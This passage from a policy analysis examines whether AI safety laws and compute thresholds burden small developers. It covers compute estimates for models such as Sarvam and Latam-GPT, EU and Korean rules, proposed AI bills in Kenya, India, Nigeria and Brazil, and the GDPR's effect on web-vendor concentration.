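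The Act caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000, which is a small penalty for a large company, and the ministry has suspended fines and most investigations for the first year. The cap is the same for every firm, so a start-up with $300,000 in annual revenue could be fined up to almost 7% of that revenue for failing to tell users that a product runs on generative AI.

### Estimating a model's compute

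Developers seldom publish their training compute, but anyone can estimate it from two figures they often do publish. If *N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads during training, then

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the compute in FLOP. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as many operations, so four more.

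For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* in the formula should count only the active parameters. Sarvam, an Indian company, trained a 105-billion-parameter model of this kind on about 12 trillion tokens, with roughly 10 billion parameters active at a time. The correct estimate is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting all 105 billion parameters would give 7.6 × 10²⁴ and wrongly place the model close to the EU's systemic-risk line.

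The next table applies the formula to five models. The South African company Lelapa AI built InkubaLM, a small model for African languages. SEA-LION comes from Singapore, a rich country, but is designed for Southeast Asian languages. Latam-GPT is Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 with further training by a Latin American project that Chile's national AI centre leads. Its row counts only that further training.

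| Model | Parameters × tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Against 10²³ | Against 10²⁵ | Against 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | 0.4 billion × 2.4 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 17,000 times below | 1.7 million times below | 17 million times below |
| SEA-LION 7B (first version) | 7 billion × 980 billion | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.4 times below | 240 times below | 2,400 times below |
| Latam-GPT | 70 billion × 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 times above | 80 times below | 800 times below |
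| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion active × 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 2.3 times above | 43 times below | 430 times below |
| Sarvam 105B | 10 billion active × 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7 times above | 14 times below | 140 times below |

None of the five developers comes near a frontier compute threshold. Sarvam would have to use fourteen times as much compute to reach even the EU's threshold. The thresholds of 10²⁶ operations also exclude much richer firms. Using third-party estimates, Schwab and colleagues place Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below that level.

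Both Sarvam models do exceed the GPAI threshold, so Sarvam would have to meet the documentation duties if it offered them in Europe, though releasing them under an open licence would reduce those duties. In the earlier example, these duties would cost the Nairobi start-up 1% to 2% of its seed round. Sarvam has far more money than that start-up, but it is still a local developer, and the EU's GPAI rules have no revenue test that would exempt it.

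### Adapting someone else's model

Most local developers start from a model that someone else has trained, so whether they become providers themselves matters more to them than the thresholds for training from scratch. Latam-GPT is a good test case because its added training used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds the GPAI threshold by itself.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a GPAI model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took

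6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Latam-GPT added 2% to that. A third would have been 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost seventeen times as much as the project used.

Adapting a model doesn't change its parameter count, so the count cancels out and the one-third rule becomes a comparison of tokens. A developer who adapts a model trained on 15 trillion tokens becomes a provider only after training it on five trillion more. InkubaLM's entire training set was 2.4 billion tokens. Few of the languages that local developers work in have close to five trillion tokens of text, so the rule exempts almost all of these developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the EU's AI Office also expected very few modifiers to qualify as providers.

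The exemption depends on knowing how much compute the original model took to train. If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate this, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²², for original models without systemic risk. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens would reach that threshold, and Latam-GPT's added training is almost four times that amount. The Chilean team can rely on the one-third rule because Meta disclosed the original model's parameter and token counts. A team that did the same work on a model whose maker disclosed neither could become a provider.

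The one-third rule is in guidelines, which the Commission can revise without the European Parliament's approval. A country that copied the AI Act's text but not the guidelines would leave its own regulator to decide when someone who modifies a model counts as a provider.

Korea has not yet settled when Article 32 duties extend to downstream firms. The ministry's non-binding guidelines make a downstream firm responsible for them if it "substantially" modifies a frontier system. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists the guidelines' examples, which include modifying a third or more of the parameters, fine-tuning that alters the system's risks, and integrating the system with a high-impact AI, the Korean term for uses such as loan decisions and medical devices. The last requires no training, so a start-up that has never trained a model but builds a lending product on an American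 one could become responsible for quarterly risk assessments by a team independent of its developers.

In August 2026 the ministry consulted on a binding notice with a narrower rule. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) describe the rule as applying to a firm whose substantial modification brings a system into scope. The firm would take on every Article 32 duty, and fine-tuning would count towards the 10²⁶ total. BSA, a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that the firm would have to assess risks from training it took no part in and cannot inspect, while the original developer, whose model was below the threshold, would have no such duties.

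That would be unfair to the modifier, but it would probably seldom happen through compute alone. A project the size of Latam-GPT adds 0.13% of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so it could push a system over only if the original developer had already reached at least 99.87%. The system would also have to meet the other two tests. The broader wording in the guidelines is a greater danger to small firms, and the ministry could remove that danger by confirming that the narrower rule replaces the broader wording.

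### Countries without a frontier developer

All of these laws come from rich jurisdictions. To see what other governments have done, Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among them Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa, as well as the EU and several other rich ones. They searched official texts up to 30 July 2026 for rules on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each relevant section of a law, guideline, strategy or bill as a separate provision, and recorded provisions as absent only after completing a search and consulting an outside expert.

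Only 22% of the provisions identified are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are in binding law, and 90 allow developers or users to assess themselves. Only the EU and Korea cover models through a capability threshold, such as training compute, or through a power to designate them. Other jurisdictions mostly define covered models by a written description or by the kind of content they produce.

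The poorer countries in the sample have very little law that could burden a frontier developer, let alone a small one. Kenya has provisions on all four subjects, but none are in binding law. Nigeria and Chile have only bills. South Africa has nothing, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. Brazil has binding provisions, but they cover courts that use AI and people who distribute synthetic campaign material, not companies that build models. The bills in several of these countries would change this if passed, and some of them have no size threshold.

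Kenya has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot be the reason if the country has few AI developers today. A developer in Nairobi could currently have frontier duties only if it sells abroad, and even then its model is almost certainly too small for them to apply. The first of the five conditions for entrenchment, that the duty applies to the local firm, is therefore not met.

The mapping supports that conclusion only for the subjects and countries it covers. It leaves out data-protection law and most rules on ordinary AI applications, so it cannot show that local developers are lightly regulated overall. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. Bangladesh is not among them, nor is Vietnam, where Park reports that an AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. The counts also measure how much a government has written, because a strict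 duty and a vague one each count once.

#### Does Korea require evaluation?

The mapping is inconsistent about how far binding evaluation duties have spread. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty on model developers, but its chapter on evaluation counts two, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act.

The Korean Act supports the abstract. In the English translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", whereas the titles of Articles 31 and 32 both describe obligations. The enforcement provisions also support the abstract. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the breaches that allow the minister to open an investigation concern Articles 31, 32 and 34. Kang's 2025 summary of the Act's duties for businesses lists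 fines for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a domestic agent and disobeying a correction order, but none for going without certification. Park's list of the Act's obligations also omits Article 30.

Schwab and colleagues therefore appear to have counted a support measure as a duty. They had no fluent Korean reader and worked partly from AI-assisted translation. Without that measure, only one of the six binding provisions, a European one, requires a model developer to evaluate its model.

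In Korea, Article 32 requires frontier developers to identify and assess their models' risks but leaves the method to lower-level rules. Developers can hardly assess those risks without testing the models, and the ministry's guidelines mention red-teaming as one source of evidence. No Korean developer had reached the threshold when Park wrote, so the distinction between requiring an assessment and prescribing its method so far matters only to a handful of American companies.

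### Whether the thresholds will keep small firms out

Supporters of frontier laws argue that thresholds keep the laws from burdening small developers. On current figures, they are right about the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Objections to these thresholds are mostly about what happens later.

By a rough estimate, Ball's objection about moving frontiers could begin to matter within a decade. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Excluding staff, data and failed experiments, a training run then costs about $140,000 at 10²³ FLOP, $14 million at 10²⁵ and $140 million at 10²⁶. If the price of computation halves every two years, these costs will fall by a factor of 32 in ten years. A run at 10²⁵ FLOP would then cost about $430,000, less than the seed round of the start-up in Nairobi, and one at 10²⁶ about $4.3 million.

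The 10²³ line shows what this looks like, since a modestly funded company can already afford to cross it.

The revenue tests in California and New York would still exempt a start-up that crossed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036 from the heaviest duties. Korea's requirement that a system use state-of-the-art technology rises automatically with the frontier. The EU's systemic-risk rules have no comparable protection. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but that takes lawyers and test results. The Commission can raise the compute threshold, and in Korea a working group is considering whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. A ministry with three people working on AI may never revise a threshold it copied from the EU in 2026.

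The Commission can also designate a GPAI model below 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold, taking into account factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. This power is reasonable because a fixed threshold would miss a dangerous model built with little compute. But it makes a firm's obligations harder to predict, since they depend on an official's decision as well as on 6 × *N* × *D*, which the firm can calculate before training. A model like InkubaLM is not at risk of designation under the EU's criteria. The risk is greater where a law lets a minister designate models on vague grounds and gives firms no practical way to appeal.

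Some researchers also want the law to cover downstream developers, the firms and individuals who modify other people's models. The main reason, given by Williams and colleagues, is that a modification can undo the original developer's safety work. For example, a company may train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and someone else may remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third rule exempts small adapters because it measures how much training they did, so it also exempts a modification that makes a model dangerous with little training.

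A rule based on added risk would cover that case, but it could also cover a two-person team. Williams and colleagues suggest that such a team might have to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents. They acknowledge that regulation can burden smaller actors disproportionately, and that a modifier may lack the information about the underlying model needed to comply. They therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers. They would add direct duties on modifiers only where modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level, with criteria to limit those duties to a subset of firms. Under that approach, a team adapting a small model to Luo would probably have no duties.

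Williams and colleagues prefer the alternative of making the original developer responsible for what others do to its model. This would still burden local developers, because the original developer could meet its duty by restricting which modifications it allows. Williams and colleagues warn that it might restrict too much. A firm in Dhaka would then have no forms to fill in or tests to pay for, but it would need a foreign company's permission to adapt the model its product depends on.

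## AI bills in Kenya, Nigeria, India and Brazil

Most of what governments in poorer countries have written about AI is not legally binding. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares government commitments across countries, found that 78% of framework coverage in Global South countries is non-binding, as strategies and guidelines usually are. The mapping of twenty jurisdictions found the same proportion, although its sample includes several rich ones.

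Lawmakers and ministers in Kenya, India, Nigeria and Brazil have all tried to go further. In Kenya and India, critics objected that the proposals would drive out local developers, and the critics largely got their way in both countries.

### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies mainly on its Data Protection Act, according to the International Science Council (2026). Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published on 19 February 2026, would have created a dedicated law. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes an independent AI Commissioner who would sort systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The Commissioner could also inspect premises, demand records and impose fines.

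The law firm Oraro & Company Advocates reproduced the bill with comments on each clause. Its main duties on companies, and the penalties for neglecting them, are these:

| Duty | Systems covered | Maximum penalty on conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and reduce them | High-risk | KES 5 million, two years in prison, or both |
| Assess effects on human rights before deployment | High-risk | No separate offence |
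| Keep records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance for five years | High-risk | No separate offence |
| Send the Commissioner an annual compliance report | High-risk | KES 1 million, six months in prison, or both |
| Tell users what the system does, how automated it is and how the firm deals with bias | All | KES 1 million, six months in prison, or both |
| Assess likely job losses | Any that is likely to affect employment | KES 5 million, two years in prison, or both |

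Five million shillings is about $38,000. The Commissioner would also keep a public register of high-risk systems, but no clause requires a firm to register or to get approval before launch.

Press accounts differ on these points. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved "high-risk" AI deployment* quotes a rule against operating a high-risk system without a commission's approval and gives a maximum prison term of three years. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, mentions a separate AI Authority and fines set as a percentage of turnover. The published bill contains none of these provisions. However, it lets the Commissioner impose administrative fines and leaves their size to regulations, which could have based them on turnover.

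The drafting was also careless. The penalty clause refers to offences under section 34, which deals with public bodies, but the offences are in section 35, so a defendant could have used the error to challenge a penalty.

### The bookkeeping tool and the bank

The bill defines high-risk systems as those "used in critical sectors", which include healthcare, education, agriculture, finance and employment. Oraro & Company Advocates' *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) points out that a large bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan might have the same duties as a small firm that uses it for bookkeeping or invoices, because both uses belong to finance. The bank's model can deny thousands of people credit, while the bookkeeping tool is unlikely to do anything worse than record an invoice incorrectly.

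The EU's AI Act avoids most of this problem by listing uses. Its list includes judging a person's creditworthiness but not bookkeeping.

Kenya might have reached the same result through regulations. Another clause defines a high-risk system as one that poses significant risks, "as prescribed by regulations", so a minister could have excluded bookkeeping. But the regulations would have come only after the Act, so a firm deciding in 2026 whether to build such a tool could not have known whether it would be excluded. Bowmans' *Kenya* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, also criticises this uncertainty and adds that the list of sectors could cover a very wide range of routine applications.

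Even if the tool had been classified as minimal-risk, its maker and users would still have some duties. Every provider and deployer would have to make the disclosures to users. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for non-personal purposes, such as a shop with an automated WhatsApp assistant. The duty to assess job losses also doesn't depend on the risk level, so a shop that bought bookkeeping software instead of hiring a clerk might need a workforce assessment. Skipping it would carry the higher of the two penalties.

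Kenya has 7.4 million micro, small and medium-sized businesses, according to Oraro & Company Advocates. If one in a hundred used AI in this way, 74,000 businesses would have disclosure duties, and an office that did not yet exist would have had to supervise them.

### What the Kenyan duties might have cost

By the European estimates, the EU's five basic requirements would cost the start-up in Nairobi about €13,000 a year if no outside examination is needed. That is less than 3% of its €500,000 seed round. At a 20% margin, the start-up would need about €65,000 a year in sales to cover it.

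The Kenyan duties overlap heavily with those five requirements, and the bill does not require a quality management system, the most expensive item in the European estimates. It would therefore probably have cost a funded start-up much less than the EU's rules would. The €13,000 figure excludes the human rights and workforce assessments, the annual reports and any fees, which the bill let the minister set later. Even if these doubled the cost, the total would be about 5% of the seed round, a burden that would not stop most companies with half a million euros.

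The duties on customers could have done more damage. The bill requires assessments from "a provider or deployer" but does not specify whether one assessment covers both. Suppose the bookkeeping tool costs €100 a year and each customer must spend two days on its own assessment. At the engineer's wage assumed earlier, two days' work would cost €160, more than the software. The shop would go back to a paper ledger, and the developer would lose the sale even if its own duties had cost it little. In the entry condition, this reduces the expected revenue, *R*, and leaves *F* unchanged.

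The five-year record-keeping rule would have been hard for many Kenyan developers to meet, however much they spent, because they adapt open-weight models and have no records of the data used to train the originals. Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, raised this problem in April. Read literally, the rule would require a small team to hold documents that only Meta or another foreign developer has, while a company that trained its own model would already have the documents it needed.

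### The committee's rejection

Ngugi reported on 16 October 2026 that the Senate's committee on information, communication and technology had rejected the bill. Its members thought the heavy fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would together push local developers out of a young market that could not absorb the cost. Ngugi thought the concern was well founded because much of Kenya's AI sector consists of start-ups with thin margins and little capital.

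The penalties support the committee's view better than the compliance costs do. A fine of KES 5 million is almost 13% of annual revenue for a firm with $300,000 in sales, but negligible for a company with $10 billion in sales. A director who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty, which matters most to founders whom the Kenyan police can reach. Oraro & Company Advocates called the punishments "reasonable and proportionate" in its commentary on the clauses, but warned in its June briefing on small businesses that the bill gives companies no clear defence for honest mistakes.

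The committee's argument shows less about who would gain. In the opinion article *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Nyongesa (2026) argued that the bill might favour established players and suggested lighter treatment for firms with a turnover below 100 million shillings (about $760,000). But the established players need not be foreign. If a lending start-up failed, its borrowers might go to a Kenyan bank. Bowmans noted that the bill would also have applied to multinationals operating in Kenya.

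By December the committee had a second reason for its position. It recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill because legislation should wait for a national AI policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. A senator could accept that reason without believing that the bill would ruin anyone. The recommendation was not a Senate vote, and even if the Senate had passed the bill, the National Assembly would still have had to consider it because it concerns county governments.

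### India's permission rule

India's government came closer than Kenya's Senate to controlling who could release a model. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. It also told them to label these models' output as possibly wrong and to report on their compliance within fifteen days. The advisory followed a dispute over an answer that Google's Gemini had given about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

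The advisory set no compute or revenue threshold and did not define adequate testing. Since every language model makes mistakes, an official could have called any of them unreliable. Start-up founders objected at once. Pratik Desai, who had spent four years working on AI for Indian farmers and was training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases, called the rule demoralising.

A permission rule can keep a firm out even if applying is free. Suppose a developer has to spend *K*, its other fixed costs, before it can apply, and the government grants permission with probability *p*. A refusal leaves it with no sales. It enters only if

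*p* × *m* × *R* ≥ *K* + *F*

With *K* at $200,000, a 20% margin and no compliance cost, break-even sales are $1 million if permission is certain and $1.25 million if the chance of permission is 80%. A one-in-five risk of refusal therefore deters this firm as much as the $50,000 compliance bill in the earlier example. Delay adds to the deterrent because a start-up has to pay its staff while it waits, but a large company can release the model elsewhere in the meantime.

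On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at the ministry, wrote on social media that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. He also described permission and labelling as a kind of insurance for platforms against consumer lawsuits. His statement answered the start-ups' immediate complaint but did not change the text of the advisory. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement for everyone and kept the labelling.

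The permission rule lasted two weeks, too short a time to observe firms leaving the market because of it. The episode does show that start-ups in a large developing country can get a rule changed quickly, which fits capture theory, in which domestic firms have an advantage in lobbying. The American companies also disliked the rule, which may have helped.

India has since chosen voluntary measures. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry released in November 2025, advise against a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws, amended where gaps appear, and on companies' voluntary commitments. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They also give roles to a cross-government governance group and to an AI Safety Institute, which would do research and testing but would not issue licences.

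The guidelines alone impose almost no new compliance costs on a small Indian developer, which must still obey the laws on data protection, consumer protection and online content. Parliament has continued to examine AI. *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues* (Toppo, 2026) summarises a committee report of 30 March 2026 on the use of AI in sectors from finance to agriculture and on India's preparedness for it.

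### Nigeria and Brazil

Nigeria's proposed AI rules are part of the much broader National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill. They are risk-based, and strictest for uses such as finance, public administration and surveillance. Providers of high-risk systems would have to file annual impact assessments covering risks, safeguards and performance. Fines could reach 10 million naira, about $7,000, or 2% of the revenue a provider earns in Nigeria.

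A percentage fine treats small firms more fairly than Kenya's flat maximum does. A start-up with $300,000 in Nigerian revenue would risk a $6,000 fine, and a foreign company with $50 million would risk $1 million. Under the Kenyan bill, both would have faced the same maximum fine of $38,000. A percentage fine would not reduce the cost of the annual assessment, however.

Early in 2026, supporters expected the Nigerian bill to pass by the end of March. It had not become law by the end of July, when the search for the twenty-jurisdiction mapping ended.

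Brazil's bill 2338/2023 has gone further through the legislature than the Kenyan one. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. It would prohibit some uses of AI and set duties for high-risk ones, such as recruitment and help with medical diagnosis. Providers of high-risk systems would have to test and document them, reduce bias, allow for human oversight and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. Fines could reach 50 million reais, about $9 million, or 2% of revenue for each violation. The bill was not yet law at the end of July 2026.

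Because the Brazilian bill defines high risk by use, a bookkeeping tool would be much less likely to be classed as high risk there than in Kenya. The bill also has separate duties for general-purpose and generative models, including an assessment of systemic risk, which makes it the only one of these bills with a part that resembles a frontier safety requirement. A Brazilian developer that adapted a model for hiring could have duties under both parts, so frontier duties and application duties are most likely to overlap in Brazil.

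The European figures remain the most detailed guide to what such assessments cost. The cost of complying with the Nigerian bill would depend on how much detail the regulator wanted in an annual assessment. One employee might finish a ten-page form in a week, but if the regulator wanted independent testing, outside fees would make up most of the cost, as they did in the Nairobi example.

### Exclusion that nobody has measured

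Critics of AI regulation can fairly cite Kenya and India as evidence that legislators and ministers take the danger to local developers seriously, but not as evidence that safety rules drove developers out. The Kenyan bill never took effect, and the committee in Nairobi was predicting what would happen. The Indian permission rule disappeared within weeks, so no firm's exit can have resulted from complying with either measure.

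A legislature has to act on predictions, but to support this one, the committee would need to know roughly how many Kenyan firms could cover their other fixed costs but not compliance as well. A survey of the revenue, margins, records and existing testing of a hundred start-ups would give a usable first estimate. Ngugi's description of thin margins and scarce capital suggests that some such firms are likely to exist, and that others would fail without any AI law.

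Stigler's point about lobbying applies here too. A founder who expects to pay for an assessment can write to the committee, but someone who will be denied a loan next year because of a faulty model doesn't yet know to object.

These proposals are weak evidence about frontier safety requirements. The Kenyan and Nigerian duties depend mainly on where and how people use a system. The Kenyan bill would not have required developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. India's advisory regulated models directly, but it lacked the kind of size threshold that keeps small firms outside the American and Korean laws. Brazil's systemic-risk duties are the exception, but they are not yet in force.

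### What the stalled bills leave uncovered

The case for the Kenyan bill begins with the lenders, employers and clinics that already use AI to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a diagnosis. Ngugi (2026) stressed in *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner* that no dedicated rules governed these uses. Mike Olukoye, a technology lawyer in Nairobi, told TechCabal that early oversight was needed to limit the harm before it spread. On 6 February 2026, two weeks before the bill was published, the High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition. According to iAfrica, the petitioners had argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk systems threatened privacy and equality.

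If a model rejects a woman's loan application in Nairobi, she already has the right to human intervention and to contest the decision under the Data Protection Act. The bill refers to that Act for these rights, so they do not depend on the bill passing. The bill would have added a check before the lender used the model, an explanation of how automated the decision was, and a regulator dedicated to AI complaints. It would also have required the lender to keep the model's outputs and performance figures for five years. Without such records, she would find it very hard to show that the model rejected women more often than men with the same income.

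The same record-keeping rule was among the most awkward for small developers, but the part that causes difficulty can be separated from the rest. A developer adapting someone else's model cannot document that model's training data, but it can easily save its own product's decisions, which are the records a rejected borrower needs. A bill that required adapters to keep only the records they can produce would remove much of the burden and keep most of the protection. If the bill also classified systems by particular use instead of by sector, the strict rules would still cover the lending model but not the bookkeeping tool.

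Some firms might also gain from a clear law. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) told investors that the bill offered longer-term certainty about Kenya's approach. A hospital may be more willing to buy from an unknown local company that can show it meets a legal standard, whereas a famous foreign brand has less need of such proof. This benefit would have been small under the bill as written, because much of the standard was left to later regulations.

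*Regulate AI, but please, don’t rush the machinery*, a Business Daily column by Sharon Nzuki, a senior associate at EY, proposed phasing in the rules. It was published two days before the report of the rejection. Kenya would start with transparency, labelling, disclosure by public bodies and guidance, and would delay punitive enforcement for high-risk systems until it had the necessary regulators and assurance services. This would spare small firms the criminal penalties in the early years, but it would also leave the woman in Nairobi without a guaranteed check on the lender's model until the second stage began.

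Kenya's government is moving faster on deepfakes. *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a technical committee proposed the framework in December. It might do part of what the bill would have done about fake images and voices, but it is unlikely to help someone whom a lender's own software has wrongly turned down.

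## How the GDPR changed competition

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 25 May 2018. Unlike the Kenyan and Indian measures, it has been in force long enough for economists to measure its effects, and they have studied it more closely than any other compliance duty on digital businesses. It covers firms in the EU, and firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of firms affected at more than 20 million. The law has no minimum firm size, as Jiménez Hernández points out in slides on the same research, although a few duties are lighter for small firms.

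Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including cookies, the small files that let a website or advertiser recognise a browser. A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use this data, and may collect only what its purpose requires. It must secure the data, keep records of its use, assess risky uses in advance, report breaches and respond to people's requests to see, correct or delete their information. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

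Some of these costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, are fixed and belong to *F* in the entry condition. Deletion requests and data security cost more as the firm grows, so they reduce the margin, *m*. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Those costs would be 3.4% of annual sales for a firm with $50 million in sales and 0.7% for one with $10 billion. The survey figures can't be applied to a start-up with $300,000 in sales, which could not afford to spend $1.7 million on compliance.

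### Websites and their vendors

The most detailed evidence concerns the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosted code and social media buttons. Researchers can see which of these vendors a site uses because a visitor's browser has to contact each one.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, as a visitor from France would see them. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR took effect and about two fewer a week later, a drop of about 15%. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, which makes explanations other than the GDPR unlikely.

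Small vendors lost the most. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each vendor's percentage market share and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, equivalent to going from 68 equal vendors to 58. The market as a whole was still far from a monopoly, but some parts of it were already highly concentrated before the law took effect. Visitor statistics, where Google Analytics dominates, scored over 4,000.

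Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Sites that dropped either Facebook or another social media vendor kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. Both companies still lost websites, with Facebook's reach falling from 49.8% of the sample to 45.0%, but their shares grew because their competitors lost even more. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6.2%.

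By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the overall concentration index had returned to their pre-GDPR levels. The main exception was advertising, which had 6.3% fewer vendors per site and a concentration index 6.3% higher than before. Johnson and colleagues are less confident in these later figures than in the one-week figures because vendor use had been growing for years, and they had no clean control group to show how much it would have grown in 2018 without the law. The GDPR may therefore have caused some lasting reduction in vendor use, even though it returned to its old level.

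Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Vendor use fell and concentration rose twice more, when the advertising industry revised its consent standard in autumn 2020 and when a French compliance deadline passed in spring 2021. Concentration seems to rise whenever websites are under pressure to cut vendors, but nobody has shown that it stays high.

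### A smaller effect in a larger sample

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. It also found that sites used fewer vendors and that Google gained share, but the gain was much smaller.

| | 27,000 sites, seen from France | 110,000 sites, seen from California |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the estimate | One week after the deadline against just before it | Six months after against twelve months before, allowing for trends |
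| Google's share before | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Google's share after | 31.9% | About 30% |
| Change in concentration index | +17% | +1.7% |

In calculating the index, Johnson and colleagues counted each Google service as a separate vendor, while Peukert and colleagues added them together. This does not explain why their results differ, because Google's total share also rose ten times as much in the first sample. The timing probably matters, since a brief spike has less weight in an estimate based on six months of data. The location probably matters too, because a scan from California records what an American visitor's browser contacts, and websites can treat Europeans differently.

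In the larger sample, Google's share rose by 1.4 percentage points in visitor statistics and 0.4 points in advertising, both of which rely on personal data. It fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players. Peukert and colleagues avoid claiming that the GDPR caused these changes, because other events may have coincided with it.

They also found that vendor use fell on non-EU websites with non-EU audiences, to which the law does not apply. They calculated market shares across all the websites together, so their evidence does not show that Google gained share on these sites, though accounts of the study sometimes say it did.

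### Why large vendors gained share

Most small vendors stayed in business but lost customers, so the change was in their expected revenue, *R*. The fixed cost of compliance, *F*, fits the website evidence poorly, because if it had driven small vendors out of business, many of them should have disappeared. Johnson and colleagues found that the vendors that left during 2018 had accounted for only 2% of the original connections between websites and vendors, and that new vendors added about as many. The largest vendor to disappear from mainly European sites had served 101 of them.

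The GDPR gave websites a legal reason to drop small vendors. A website can be jointly responsible for a violation that involves its vendor, and users can sue the website for damages. A site that cannot check how a small vendor handles data can protect itself by dropping that vendor or by choosing a large one with the resources to survive a legal challenge. A small vendor can therefore lose business even if it has complied with every rule, because its customers cannot easily verify that it has.

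Peukert and colleagues suggest this explanation, and Johnson and colleagues consider it possible, but neither team could observe why websites chose their vendors. Some sites may have kept the better product. Johnson and colleagues have evidence against another theory, that sites kept well-known vendors because visitors consent more readily to familiar names. The concentration index rose by 25 points both on sites with consent software and on sites without it.

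An earlier draft, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), *Privacy & market concentration*, includes a model in which the law imposes no compliance cost on vendors at all. A website earns revenue *R*<sub>w</sub> with the help of its vendors and pays them *P*. It believes that it will be fined 4% of its revenue with probability *α*. Ignoring its other costs, it expects to keep

(1 − 0.04 × *α*) × *R*<sub>w</sub> − *P*

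As *α* rises, the vendors' services are worth less to the website. Vendors with high costs cannot lower their prices enough to keep its business, so they drop out and the cheapest vendors gain share. The model explains the direction of the change better than its size. Even if a fine were certain, it would reduce the value of the vendors' services by only 4%. In this model, that is too little to make a site with few other costs cut 15% of its vendors. Fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or larger losses would have to account for the rest.

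The GDPR's restrictions on data use can also favour large firms, even when compliance is cheap and customers trust small vendors. Concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors likely to use personal data and by 5.6% among the others. Peukert and colleagues point out that a company takes less legal risk moving data between its own services than sharing it with another company. Most internet users also use at least one Google product, so Google can ask them for consent directly, and that consent can cover many of its services. A small vendor has to rely on other companies' websites to ask for consent.

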